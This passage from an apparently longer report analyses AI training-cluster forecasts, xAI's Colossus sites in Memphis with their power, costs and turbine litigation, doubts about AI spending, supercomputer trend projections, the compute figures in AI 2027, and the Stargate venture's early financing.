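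Insiders know which sites a company has secured and how many chips it has on order, information that a trend line doesn't include. This knowledge is most useful for short-range forecasts. Aschenbrenner noted that a buyer might wait a year for chips and much longer for power, land, permits and construction. A supercomputer due in 2026 therefore had to be well into preparation by March 2024, when the Stargate report appeared, and its likely location and price were already circulating. For the 2028 machine, the reporters' sources had early cost estimates and several possible power supplies, including nuclear plants. A plan four years ahead is mostly an intention, and the planners may well have set its size by extending the trend themselves.

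Insiders also have reasons to forecast high costs. Amodei told his interviewer in June 2024, half in jest, that Anthropic was "always interested" in getting to the next level of scale. His company needed investors who believed that each generation of models would cost several times more than the last. This is a reason to give less weight to his highest forecasts, though it does not make them insincere.

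Forecasts extrapolated from trends are not shaped by such a motive, and they come with a measured margin of error. But they assume that the next tenfold increase will be as easy to achieve as the last. The growth that Cottier and colleagues measured ended with hardware worth around $1 billion, which companies could house in ordinary data centers and run from the existing grid. Two more tenfold increases would take the cost to $100 billion and the power to several gigawatts. The 90% interval cannot account for the risk of a shortage that had never arisen in the data.

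The forecasts were also not independent, so their similar dates for the $100 billion cluster are weaker evidence than they seem. Aschenbrenner cited the $100 billion plan as a sign that his table was coming true, although the plan was for up to 5 GW by 2030, at most half the power he projected for 2028.

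## xAI's Colossus clusters in Memphis, 2024 to 2026

xAI, the company Elon Musk founded to develop the chatbot Grok, built two of the largest training clusters of their time in Memphis, Tennessee. Colossus 1 started up in September 2024 with 100,000 H100s, the size that Aschenbrenner had given for the largest cluster of that year. Colossus 2 passed a million H100-equivalents in June 2026. Musk has announced some milestones well before the sites reached them, so the table uses the dates and estimates in Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* and Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*.

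| Date | Site | Chips added | Total H100-equivalents | IT power | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 September 2024 | Colossus 1 | 100,000 H100s | 100,000 | 139 MW | $5.3 billion |
| 17 February 2025 | Colossus 1 | 50,000 H100s and 50,000 H200s | 200,000 | 278 MW | $10.5 billion |
| 22 July 2025 | Colossus 1 | 30,000 B200s | 276,000 | 340 MW | $12.9 billion |
| 19 October 2025 | Colossus 2 | 110,000 GB200s | 278,000 | 239 MW | $9.1 billion |
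| 6 April 2026 | Colossus 2 | 110,000 GB300s | 556,000 | 490 MW | $18.6 billion |
| 15 June 2026 | Colossus 2 | 220,000 GB300s | 1,112,000 | 946 MW | $35.8 billion |
| 25 February 2027 (projected) | Colossus 2 | | 1,824,000 | 1,531 MW | $58.0 billion |

The costs are again IT power multiplied by about $38 million per megawatt. For these two sites, they can be roughly checked against SpaceX's accounts.

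### Colossus 1

xAI saved time by reusing a building, a former Electrolux factory in an industrial park in South Memphis. Musk announced in early September 2024 that 100,000 H100s were online after 122 days of work, and Hetzner (2024), in *Elon Musk’s just fired up Colossus*, reported that he aimed to double the cluster within a few months. The 122 days are plausible. Epoch AI saw the first construction on 24 April, a new road on the site, and dates the full 100,000 chips to 131 days later. Data Center Frontier's *The Colossus Supercomputer* puts the installation of the chips themselves at 19 days. For comparison, SpaceX's *S-1/A#2*, an amended version of the filing for its stock market listing, gives about two years as the industry benchmark for a 100 MW data center on empty land.

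Electricity was harder to get than the building. The chips and servers alone needed 139 MW, but the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federal utility that supplies the region, approved a 150 MW supply only in November 2024, after the cluster had started up. In the meantime, xAI relied heavily on mobile gas generators. Cleanview, a firm that tracks energy projects, dates the first to about four months before startup. By May 2025 the site was getting 150 MW from the grid, and xAI had asked for another 150 MW. Aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines at the peak. xAI removed many of them once new substations were working, leaving 12 with a combined capacity of about 198 MW. Adding 300 MW from the grid brings the total to about 500 MW. This fits well with Epoch AI's estimate of 340 MW of IT power, which would normally mean a facility of about 480 MW.

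The promised doubling took five and a half months. On 17 February 2025, xAI reported running jobs on more than 150,000 GPUs. The report is unusually good evidence that the site was a single training cluster. By then the estimated cost was $10.5 billion, about what reporters had said the cluster Microsoft planned for 2026 would cost.

Epoch AI estimates that usable capacity fell from 340 MW to 268 MW in September 2025, while xAI was replacing air-cooled chillers with cooling towers, and stayed there until November, when a third substation was due to start supplying the building.

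Meta and Microsoft had clusters of similar size. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told investors in October 2024 that the company was training its Llama 4 models on more than 100,000 H100s. Press reports described a Microsoft site in Arizona with roughly 100,000 H100s for OpenAI. Neither company announced a start date as precisely as Musk did, so Colossus 1 may not have been the first cluster of its size to run, though it was the first to be widely known.

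### Colossus 2 and its power plant

On 7 March 2025, xAI acquired a million-square-foot warehouse in Memphis and two adjacent sites totaling 100 acres, according to SemiAnalysis. By 22 August, SemiAnalysis counted 119 air-cooled chillers, enough for about 200 MW, or roughly 110,000 GB200s. Epoch AI counted 121 chillers in an 8 September image. Both counts agree with SpaceX's later disclosure that the first cluster there had about 110,000 GB200s and 210 MW of "compute power", which Epoch AI interprets as server power.

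SpaceX says it brought this first cluster online in 91 days, faster than Colossus 1. That count must start well after the purchase on 7 March, since Epoch AI dates the cluster to October, about seven and a half months later. The 122 days for Colossus 1 run from close to the start of construction, so the two figures don't show that xAI had become faster.

The original schedule was also more ambitious. Particle.news' *Musk Unveils Colossus 2, a Gigawatt-Scale xAI Supercomputer to Train Grok 5* summarized reports that the first phase would come online in late July or early August 2025 and that the site would reach roughly 1 GW by January 2026, with a possible expansion to 3 GW. Musk said Grok 5 would begin training in September. The first phase came online about two and a half months late. SpaceX's filing from around the time of its June 2026 listing described Grok 5 as still in training at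 the site.

The local grid could not supply Colossus 2 in time, so xAI acquired a disused Duke Energy plant in Southaven, Mississippi, just across the border from the data center, and began installing gas turbines there. Epoch AI suggests that xAI may have chosen Mississippi to get faster approval. Some of the turbines come from Solaris Energy Infrastructure, which rents them out. gentic.news describes a joint venture for 900 MW of turbines, owned 50.1% by Solaris and 49.9% by xAI, which means xAI does not have to pay the full purchase price.

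The NAACP, which is suing over the turbines, counted at least 27 at the plant in April 2026, with a capacity of at least 495 MW. Gaffney reported in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus* that by July, Mississippi regulators had counted 69 temporary turbines and the plant's capacity had reached about 1,775 MW. That is about a third more than the roughly 1.3 GW that a facility with 946 MW of IT power would normally need at its peak. The surplus may be there to cover breakdowns and maintenance, or to power the next buildings.

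The site also has batteries that can absorb sudden swings in the chips' power demand. Canary Media's *xAI has quietly built a massive battery* reported that a satellite image from July 2026 showed 720 Tesla Megapacks, which are battery systems the size of shipping containers.

### The gigawatt claim of January 2026

In mid-January 2026, Musk announced that Colossus 2 was running as the first gigawatt-scale training cluster. Komersant's *Musk's company is the first in the world* reported that he also promised 1.5 GW by April. Within days, Epoch AI contradicted him with a satellite image. A gigawatt would have matched the 550,000 Blackwell chips planned for the site, but Tom's Hardware reported only about 350 MW of cooling there, which cannot support that load for long.

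Epoch AI's current estimate for that month is lower still, at 239 MW of IT power, because the second group of chips was not yet running. No reasonable adjustment accounts for the difference. Converting this estimate to facility power gives about 335 MW. Even if the cooling estimate were too low by a factor of 1.4, the site could have cooled only 490 MW. Adding all of Colossus 1 brings the two sites' combined facility power to only about 800 MW.

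Musk may have been counting the capacity the site was designed for. The glossary in SpaceX's *S-1/A#1*, an earlier version of the filing, defines "gigawatt-scale" infrastructure as facilities "designed to generate, transmit, or consume" about a gigawatt or more. By that definition, a cluster can be gigawatt-scale before most of its chips arrive. A few months after Musk's post, SpaceX wrote that Colossus 1 and 2 together provided about 1.0 GW of compute power, which is hard to reconcile with Colossus 2 alone providing a gigawatt in January.

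Colossus 2 passed a gigawatt of total facility power between April and mid-June, about three to five months after Musk said it had. Epoch AI estimates that the site had 490 MW of IT power in early April and 946 MW in mid-June. The June estimate depends partly on SpaceX's own description of its next phase of expansion, which would add at least 220,000 GB300s and over 400 MW, but two physical checks support it. The cooling equipment in the June pictures could handle about 850 MW, and the turbines could supply about 900 MW. Any of the three June figures implies more than a gigawatt of facility power.

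Elon Musk promised 1.5 GW by April, but the site had 490 MW of IT power, or roughly 700 MW for the whole facility, less than half of what he promised. In August, Epoch AI expected the site to reach 1.5 GW of IT power in February 2027, when a third building should be complete. Even so, xAI reached about a gigawatt within 15 months of buying a warehouse.

ServerNews' *Spam и Gun Range* (2026) reported in November that Musk had announced two more SpaceX sites in Southaven, Gun Range and Spam, both due by the end of the year. Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2026), in the SemiAnalysis article *Elon Is Doing It Again*, expected Gun Range to take about four months to build, and a further building in Memphis, nicknamed MiniHard, about five. They wrote that Colossus 2 would add nearly 2 GW in just under a year, and that SpaceX was aiming for about 13 GW across all its sites in 2027, of which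 3.6 GW was under construction. These figures are for announced or unfinished capacity. Knuhtsen and colleagues also estimated that SpaceX had secured over 8 GW of power, less than the over 9 GW that the data centers they had identified would need.

On 29 November, Musk wrote that SpaceX was connecting Colossus 2 to TVA's 500-kilovolt network, which would provide almost a gigawatt of additional power. Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026) pointed out that TVA had given no capacity, date or route for the line, and that its last documented approval was for an unspecified amount above 100 MW. After January's claim, it seems sensible not to count the additional power until TVA or a satellite picture confirms it.

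### What xAI has spent

According to SpaceX's filing, the capital expenditure of its AI business, which consists of xAI and the social network X, was $0.5 billion in 2023, $5.6 billion in 2024, $12.7 billion in 2025 and $7.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026. The total, $26.5 billion, is about 16% less than Epoch AI's cost estimates for the two sites in early April 2026, which add up to $31.5 billion. At the end of 2025, the gap was about 14%.

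The true gap could be wider, since some of the money spent by March must have gone toward the 220,000 chips that came online by June. Other companies own some of the equipment, such as the Solaris turbines, which may explain part of the gap. Any chips that xAI leased might also be missing from the total.

Cheap construction is another likely reason. SpaceX says that construction at Colossus 2 cost far less per megawatt than industry benchmarks. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* reported that an earlier draft of the filing gave a cost of $2.7 million per megawatt for the first two clusters. Morningstar used this figure to calculate that one customer's rent would pay back SpaceX's investment in under a month. That can't be right if the $2.7 million covers only construction, as the public filing's wording suggests, because the chips and other equipment cost roughly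 ten times as much.

If construction cost $2.7 million per megawatt instead of the $12 million Epoch AI assumes, the April total for both sites falls to about $27 billion, almost exactly what SpaceX reports having spent. The close match is partly luck, since other factors could change either number. But it suggests that Colossus 2 may have cost closer to $27 billion than $36 billion as of June 2026. Both figures are still far below $100 billion for a single site.

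The AI business had revenue of $3.2 billion and an operating loss of $6.4 billion in 2025, so it could not have paid for that year's $12.7 billion of capital expenditure out of its own income. The money had to come from investors and lenders, and since the merger it can also come from the rest of SpaceX. SpaceX's internet and satellite business earned an operating profit of $4.4 billion in 2025, and the stock market listing in June 2026 raised $75 billion.

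### The dispute over the turbines

xAI's speed depended on running turbines before it had ordinary air permits for them, and at both sites this led to legal challenges. At Colossus 1, the permit covered 15 turbines, while photographs had shown 35. The permit itself dates from July 2025, ten months after the cluster started up, and the Southern Environmental Law Center, a group of environmental lawyers, appealed against it.

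The larger dispute is over xAI's turbines in Southaven, Mississippi. In July 2025, the state's environmental regulator told xAI that the turbines would not need permits because it considered them mobile, as they sat on trailers, and temporary, as each would stay for less than 12 months. According to the NAACP, xAI then installed turbines without permits between August and December. In April 2026, the NAACP sued xAI and its subsidiary MZX Tech under the Clean Air Act, which lets private groups sue alleged polluters. It estimates that the 27 turbines it counted could emit about 1,700 tons a year of nitrogen oxides, which help form smog. It wants the court to order pollution controls and impose penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*).

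Nearby residents complain most directly about the noise. Taylor Logsdon, who lives in a Southaven neighborhood beside the plant, told Gaffney that her family could not afford to move, and her children said the turbines kept them awake at night. Gaffney found that a $7 million sound wall did little to muffle the plant's constant drone. By late October, Musk's company was trying to buy hundreds of nearby homes, which Knuhtsen and colleagues interpret as a way to quiet the complaints and house construction workers.

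xAI's defense is that it relied on the Mississippi regulator's advice. It also argued that lawsuits by citizen groups under the Clean Air Act are unconstitutional, because they usurp the government's power to enforce the law. The federal government has not been consistent. The Decoder reported that the Environmental Protection Agency had found that xAI was running turbines in violation of federal law. But in June 2026 the Justice Department moved to join the NAACP case on xAI's side and asked the court to dismiss it, arguing that shutting off Colossus 2's power would threaten AI innovation and national security. The Pentagon uses Grok, and one of its officials told the court that only four proprietary frontier models could support national security work.

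On 19 October, Judge Debra Brown let the Justice Department take part in the case but ruled that it could not end it on its own, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026). The NAACP's lawyers at Earthjustice welcomed the decision in *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026), describing such suits as a backstop for communities when regulators fail to act. Four days later the department filed a new complaint, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *U.S. Moves to Block NAACP Suit Over xAI Grok Turbines* (2026), asking the judge to declare that the case cannot proceed over the government's objection.

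On 30 October, Brown also rejected xAI's own motion to dismiss. She accepted that the Mississippi regulator had told xAI about the exemption, but held that the regulator's view did not bind the court and that the plant was not a "mobile source" under the federal rules that Mississippi's plan adopts. She has not yet decided whether xAI is liable. *SpaceX's Colossus 2 Is Plugging Into the TVA Grid* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Mississippi has issued a permit for 41 turbines.

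The possible fines help explain why xAI did not wait. If the court treated each of the 27 turbines as one violation, the maximum penalty would be about $3.4 million a day, or $1.2 billion a year. Cleanview, as quoted by Gaffney, estimates that AI data centers can bring in $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt, so the 495 MW from those turbines could support $5 billion to $6 billion of annual revenue. An order to stop running the turbines would hurt xAI far more than the fines, at least until the new grid connection works. SpaceX warned investors in its filing that injunctions or revoked permits could harm its AI business.

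### Who owns and uses the clusters

SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026 and turned it into a division called SpaceXAI. SpaceX says it owns and operates both clusters, and Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI as the owner of the chips. Solaris, however, has a share in the power plant's turbines.

In May 2026, xAI's competitor Anthropic agreed to take all of Colossus 1's capacity, which Anthropic put at more than 300 MW and over 220,000 GPUs. Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026) reported that Anthropic had been struggling to meet demand and announced looser usage limits for its subscribers along with the deal. Anthropic probably wanted the chips at least partly to answer users' questions. If so, the best-known training cluster of 2024 may no longer be used mainly for training, although its chips, power and cost are the same.

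The full contract covers about 325,000 GPUs across both sites. Subtracting those at Colossus 1 leaves roughly 100,000 at Colossus 2, a little under a quarter of the 440,000 there in June. SpaceXAI also uses Colossus 2, including to train Grok 5, and so does Cursor, a maker of AI coding tools that SpaceX supplied with computing before buying it. Knuhtsen and colleagues name Google as another customer of SpaceX's computing business.

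Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for Colossus 1, after a reduced rate in May and June 2026, under a contract that runs until May 2029. If the contract lasts that long, the payments will total about $44 billion, compared with the $26.5 billion that SpaceX's AI business had invested by March 2026. But after the first three months, either company can end the agreement with 90 days' notice, so SpaceX could take Colossus 1 back for its own training runs.

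## Doubts about the spending and the revised forecasts of 2025

xAI was not alone in spending far more on chips than its AI products earned. In June 2024, while it was still fitting out Colossus 1, two widely read analyses argued that the industry's spending was far ahead of anything it could expect to earn. Early in 2025, two pieces of news seemed to bear them out. Investors took notice of a Chinese company's report, published the month before, that it had trained a leading model for under $6 million, and analysts revealed that Microsoft had been dropping data center leases. If investors had lost confidence then, nobody would have paid for the larger clusters in the forecasts.

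### Cahn's $600 billion question

David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, asked how much AI products would have to earn to justify the chips that companies were buying. His answer, in Sequoia's *AI’s $600B Question*, was Nvidia's expected yearly sales doubled twice:

required revenue = Nvidia's yearly sales × 2 × 2

His total of $600 billion implies GPU sales of about $150 billion a year. He doubled this to $300 billion because GPUs account for half the cost of a data center, and energy, buildings and backup generators account for the rest. He doubled it again because he assumed that the companies that rent the computing keep half of their revenue as gross margin.

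Cahn then subtracted the AI revenue he could imagine companies earning. In an earlier version of the article, from September 2023, he had credited Google, Microsoft, Apple and Meta with $10 billion a year each in new AI revenue, and six other companies with $5 billion each. That left a gap of $125 billion out of a required $200 billion. By June 2024, the gap had grown to $500 billion, even with a few more companies added. He called these assumptions generous, since OpenAI, which had most of the AI revenue among startups, was making only $3.4 billion a year.

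Bernstein's 2026 breakdown supports the first doubling, since GPUs and networking make up just over half of the upfront cost of a gigawatt of capacity. The second doubling is more debatable, because investors may accept thin margins for years while a market grows. Without the second doubling, the requirement is $300 billion.

In Cahn's 2023 wording, as quoted by Buteau, each year's chips had to bring in $200 billion over their *lifetime*, though the formula is easy to misread as requiring that revenue within the year. If spending is flat, the distinction makes no difference, because the revenue needed each year still equals one year's requirement. But if spending doubles every year and chips earn revenue evenly over five years, the revenue needed in the latest year is (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16) ÷ 5, or about 39%, of the formula's result. For 2024 that is about $230 billion, still many times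 what AI was earning. Fast growth therefore postpones part of the requirement, and the full amount is needed once growth stops.

Critics of the 2023 article had compared GPUs to railroads, which companies built before there was traffic to fill them. Cahn partly agreed, but the owner of the only track between two cities can charge what it likes, while many companies rent out GPUs by the hour. He expected competition to push rental prices down to the cost of running the GPUs. Chips also lose value as better ones appear, and he thought buyers overestimated what an H100 would be worth after three or four years. He still expected AI to create a great deal of value for founders and their customers, who would get cheap computing, while investors in the data centers took the losses.

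His one prediction with a rough date was that Nvidia's next generation of chips would cause another shortage in late 2024 and "a final surge in demand", after which customers would have stockpiled enough to cut their orders.

### Covello's argument at Goldman Sachs

Goldman Sachs' *Gen AI* (2024) collected interviews and analysis on whether roughly $1 trillion of planned spending on data centers, chips and the power grid would pay off. Jim Covello, the bank's head of global equity research, was the report's strongest critic of the spending. He argued that AI was so expensive that it had to solve complex problems to earn an adequate return, which it was not designed to do. He also argued that AI was an expensive substitute for fairly cheap work, unlike the internet, which had been a cheap substitute for something expensive even in its early days.

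He also doubted that the price would fall far enough, because it was starting high and GPUs are so hard to make that Nvidia might never face real competition. Even where AI did save companies money, he expected rivals to adopt it too and competition to erase the gains.

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, estimated that AI would raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years. He assumed that AI could affect about 20% of tasks and that 23% of those would be worth the cost of automating within the decade, or 4.6% of all tasks. He then multiplied this by average labor savings of 27% and adjusted for labor being only part of the cost. Allowing for harder tasks lowered his estimate to 0.53%. Joseph Briggs, an economist at Goldman Sachs, expected a gain of 9%. Most of the difference comes from Briggs's assumptions that AI would eventually automate 25% of all work and that displaced workers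 would move into new kinds of jobs.

Two of the bank's stock analysts, Kash Rangan and Eric Sheridan, also disagreed with Covello. Sheridan noted that spending was no larger relative to company revenues than in earlier technology booms. Rangan thought this boom was safer than earlier ones because rich companies with large customer bases were leading it.

Covello gave no date for a collapse. He warned that a bubble could take a long time to burst and that suppliers of AI infrastructure would do well in the meantime. His view is therefore hard to test against the clusters, since several more years of building would be consistent with it.

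### DeepSeek's $5.6 million model

In December 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a technical report on its model V3. Training had taken 2.788 million GPU-hours on Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 made for sale in China. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, this came to $5.576 million. The figure drew little attention until 20 January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, a model built on V3 that rivaled OpenAI's o1. A week later Nvidia's shares fell 17% in one day, which cut its market value by almost $600 billion. Investors questioned whether anyone would need a $100 billion cluster if a model nearly as good as the best could be trained for a few million dollars.

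The $5.576 million was the rental cost of V3's final training run. DeepSeek said in the same report that this figure excluded earlier research and experiments. The figure also left out salaries, the price of the chips, and the extra training that turned V3 into R1. V3 was trained on 2,048 GPUs. A cluster of that size would cost about $100 million, or about 18 times the published figure, at the $50,000 per H100, including overheads, that Aschenbrenner used in 2024. SemiAnalysis estimated that all of DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion.

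V3's cost is fairly compared with the rental cost of other final training runs. Cottier and colleagues estimate that cost at about $80 million for GPT-4. V3 cost about a fourteenth as much a little over two years later, so the cost fell by roughly a factor of three a year. Amodei, who put the normal decline at about a factor of four a year, argued in an essay that January that V3 was in line with an existing trend. He also argued that companies respond to cheaper training by building better models, so their total spending rises.

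The large companies' budgets fit his view. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) lists their announced plans for 2025 as $100 billion at Amazon, $80 billion at Microsoft, $75 billion at Google and $65 billion at Meta. Microsoft and Meta had announced theirs before Nvidia's shares fell and did not cut them. Google and Amazon announced theirs in the first week of February, when DeepSeek was already widely known. The four plans add up to $320 billion. Actual spending in 2025 was higher. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) puts it at $380 billion for the five largest US technology firms, and Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* puts it at $416 billion for the group.

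### The leases Microsoft dropped

In late February 2025, analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen wrote that Microsoft had canceled US data center leases totaling a couple of hundred megawatts and had allowed preliminary agreements for more than a gigawatt to lapse. They suggested that Microsoft might have more capacity on the way than it needed. A month later, they estimated that it had abandoned about 2 gigawatts of projects in the United States and Europe over the previous six months.

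Microsoft replied that it was still on course to spend more than $80 billion in the fiscal year ending in June. It said it might slow or adjust its building in some places but would keep growing in every region.

TD Cowen's second note attributed the abandoned capacity more specifically to Microsoft's decision not to take on additional training work for OpenAI, and reported that Google and Meta had picked up some of it. This explanation fits later events better than a general glut does. OpenAI had been free to look for other suppliers since January 2025, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* lists Oracle and CoreWeave alongside Microsoft as its main suppliers by 2026. OpenAI's total capacity grew from 0.6 GW at the end of 2024 to 1.9 GW in 2025. By the end of April 2025, Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, was telling investors to expect a shortage of AI capacity beyond June.

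The canceled leases still made one of the 2024 forecasts less likely to come true. The original Stargate plan depended on Microsoft paying for OpenAI's largest machine, and Microsoft no longer wanted to.

### The growth trend, measured on whole clusters

Two new forecasts came out in April 2025, when worry about overbuilding was at its height. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) measured the growth of clusters directly, whereas earlier work had mostly inferred it from models. Its dataset covers 500 systems that started up between 2019 and early 2025, each on one contiguous campus and with at least 1% of the computing speed of the leading system at the time. Systems defined this way correspond much more closely to training clusters than a company's total spending does.

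"Trends in AI Supercomputers" bases its growth estimates on the 57 systems that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they started up. Computing speed grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, with more chips and faster chips contributing equally. Hardware cost grew by a factor of 1.9 a year (90% confidence interval 1.8 to 2.1) and power by a factor of 2.0 (1.6 to 2.2). The paper's projections start from Colossus 1 as it stood in March 2025.

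| Date | H100-equivalents (16-bit) | Chips | Power | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 (Colossus 1) | 200,000 | 200,000 | 300 MW | $7 billion |
| June 2026 | 500,000 | 300,000 | 600 MW | $14 billion |
| June 2027 | 1 million | 500,000 | 1 GW | $25 billion |
| June 2028 | 3 million | 800,000 | 2 GW | $50 billion |
| June 2029 | 8 million | 1.3 million | 5 GW | $100 billion |
| June 2030 | 20 million | 2 million | 9 GW | $200 billion |

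The hardware cost excludes the building, which the researchers suggested would add about $10 billion per gigawatt. With the building included, the projected cost of the leading cluster passes $100 billion between mid-2028 and mid-2029, a year or two after Amodei's date. The projection for 2030 has a fifth of the computing and less than a tenth of the electric power in Aschenbrenner's table.

The dataset covers only 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity, though it includes about half of the systems behind the 25 largest training runs. The researchers expected 90% of their cost estimates to be within a factor of three of the actual cost. The growth rates are probably too low for company clusters, because government machines such as Summit at Oak Ridge National Laboratory still led the list in 2019 and their successors grew slowly. The speed of companies' leading systems had grown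 by a factor of 2.7 a year, compared with 1.9 for public systems, and the researchers noted that using company growth rates alone would raise every projection.

On the other hand, starting from Colossus 1 raises the projections. Colossus 1 cost about eight times as much as the system that had led the list nine months earlier, and the table's projections are calculated as if that jump were permanent.

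Pilz and colleagues thought that companies could get the chips and money for 2030, but probably not 9 GW at one site. They expected companies to spread training runs across several campuses instead. So far, power has grown faster than they projected. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, compared with every 13 months in Pilz and colleagues' data.

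### The compute figures in AI 2027

AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* is a month-by-month scenario of how AI might overtake human researchers, written by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors. It follows an invented company, OpenBrain, that represents whichever company is in the lead. Dean, one of the co-authors, wrote *Compute Forecast* to support the scenario's numbers. The table combines his figures with those in *AI 2027* and in the footnotes that Manuel reproduced on the Effective Altruism Forum. Where the figures differ, the table gives both.

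| OpenBrain | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average computing in use, H100-equivalents | 1 million | 4 million |
| Computing online late in the year, H100-equivalents | 2.5 million | at least 5 million |
| Cost of the equipment in use | $100 billion | $200 billion |
| Yearly cost of computing | $12.5 or $16 billion | $30 or $40 billion |
| Power | 2 GW | 6 GW |
| Revenue | $14 billion | $35 or $45 billion |

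The scenario's $100 billion figure for 2025 covers everything one company uses, whoever owns it, so it is best compared with the cost of a fleet. A reader skimming the scenario could easily mistake it for the cost of a single cluster, because the footnote that gives the figure uses the word "cluster". The footnote describes a network of campuses across the country, joined by billions of dollars' worth of fiber-optic cable.

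The scenario assumes that the cables let distant campuses work almost as if they were next door, but OpenBrain never trains on all of its chips at once. Dean expected about 40% of them to work on training and the rest to generate data, run experiments and serve customers. His shares imply about 650,000 H100-equivalents for the model trained from July 2025 to February 2026, and 1.9 million for the one trained over the following year. These are the figures to compare with Colossus 2, which had 1.1 million H100-equivalents in June 2026. At the scenario's own prices, the chips training the second model would be worth very roughly $70 billion.

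The scenario's projection for a single site is more modest. Its largest centralized cluster, a Chinese government project beside a nuclear power plant, has 2 million H100-equivalents and 2 GW of power in early 2027.

### Revenue and spending in 2026

Spending sped up after each warning, so anyone who took the doubts of 2024 as a forecast that it would soon fall was wrong. Cahn's "final surge" was followed by larger ones. Vanguard puts the capital expenditure of the largest cloud companies at $241 billion in 2024, $416 billion in 2025 (up 73%) and $777 billion in 2026 (up 87%), although the 2026 figure is still partly an estimate.

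His prediction of falling rents has also failed so far. In 2026, computing on three- to six-month contracts cost two to four times as much as on long ones, which suggests a shortage. Anthropic's contract with SpaceX works out to $5 to $8 per GPU-hour, depending on whether the payment covers every chip in the contract or only those at Colossus 1. Most of those chips date from 2024 and early 2025, and DeepSeek had assumed $2 an hour for similar ones. It is too early to judge his claim about the value of an H100 after three or four years, because the oldest at Colossus 1 have been running for little more than two.

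Cahn was closer to right about revenue, his main question. OpenAI's revenue grew from $3.4 billion a year in mid-2024 to an annual rate of about $20 billion at the end of 2025, slightly more than the $18 billion forecast in *AI 2027*, according to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). By spring 2026, OpenAI's annual rate was reportedly $25 billion or more and Anthropic's was $19 billion to $20 billion. Their combined revenue was less than half of the $100 billion that Cahn had been willing to assume for the industry two years earlier.

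Applying his 50% margin to $777 billion of spending raises the requirement from his original $600 billion to about $1.55 trillion. Not all of that spending is for AI, but the requirement would still exceed $600 billion unless AI's share were under two fifths. The gap in dollars is therefore almost certainly wider than in 2024, though it has narrowed in relative terms because OpenAI's revenue grew about sevenfold in two years while spending roughly tripled.

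The two companies' sales understate total AI revenue. Google, Meta and Microsoft also make money from AI, but outsiders mostly can't separate it from their advertising and software sales. Adding the cloud companies' AI sales would count some money twice, and part of that money comes from investors. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, triple its 2025 spending and about twice its annualized revenue in spring 2026.

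Covello has revised part of his case. In a conversation that Goldman Sachs published two years after the original report, he said that consumers had taken up AI much faster than he expected, but that most still used free versions, so the economics depended on businesses. The early evidence from businesses goes against him. Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, was bringing in over $500 million a year by September 2025, after usage had grown more than tenfold in three months. His doubts that prices would fall look even weaker. *AI 2027* cites an estimate that the cost of a given level of ability falls about 50-fold a year, and even a far slower decline would contradict him. The total bill has not fallen, because companies keep moving to larger models. *At some point you've got to make money* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported in June that Covello was still asking when the investment would pay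 off.

The economists Wachter and Wachter write that the five largest technology firms risk bankruptcy unless expected profits grow in line with their spending. They use the spending to work out how large a productivity boom would be needed to match it.

Investors have so far been willing to wait. But Vanguard reports a consensus forecast that the cloud companies' spending will reach $1.1 trillion in 2027 and then stay between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion a year until 2030. If growth does stop there, the allowance for rapid growth in Cahn's formula will no longer apply, and revenue from the chips will have to cover their full cost in the same years in which the 2024 forecasts place the largest clusters.

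## Stargate and the Abilene campus

As Microsoft stepped back, OpenAI turned to other companies to pay for its largest clusters. At the White House on 21 January 2025, President Trump announced a joint venture called Stargate, the same name as the March 2024 plan. Sam Altman was there with his partners in the venture, Masayoshi Son, the chief executive of the Japanese investment company SoftBank, and Larry Ellison, the chairman of the cloud company Oracle. The venture's first campus, in Abilene, Texas, had six of its eight buildings running by September 2026.

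### The $500 billion announcement

OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) described a new company that "intends to invest $500 billion over the next four years" in AI infrastructure for OpenAI in the United States. The company would start deploying $100 billion "immediately". Its first shareholders would be SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX, an investment fund from the United Arab Emirates. SoftBank took responsibility for finances and OpenAI for operations, with SoftBank's Masayoshi Son as chairman. The technology partners were Arm, Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle and OpenAI.

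This was a statement of intent, and the partners were still finalizing definitive agreements. They did not break down the $100 billion by investor. Others described the plan in stronger terms. Trump told the audience that the company would invest "$500 billion at least", according to Just Security, and the financial data company S&P Global titled its research note *SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX commit to $100B for Stargate AI infrastructure* (2025).

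The financing documented for that month is far smaller, about 3% of the $100 billion. *Kirkland Advises Blue Owl Funds on JV and Financing for Development* (2025), by the law firm Kirkland & Ellis, describes a $3.4 billion joint venture between Crusoe, a data center developer, and funds run by the asset manager Blue Owl. The venture would build the first 206 MW at Abilene, partly with a $2.3 billion loan arranged by JPMorgan Chase. The document names neither SoftBank nor MGX as an investor.

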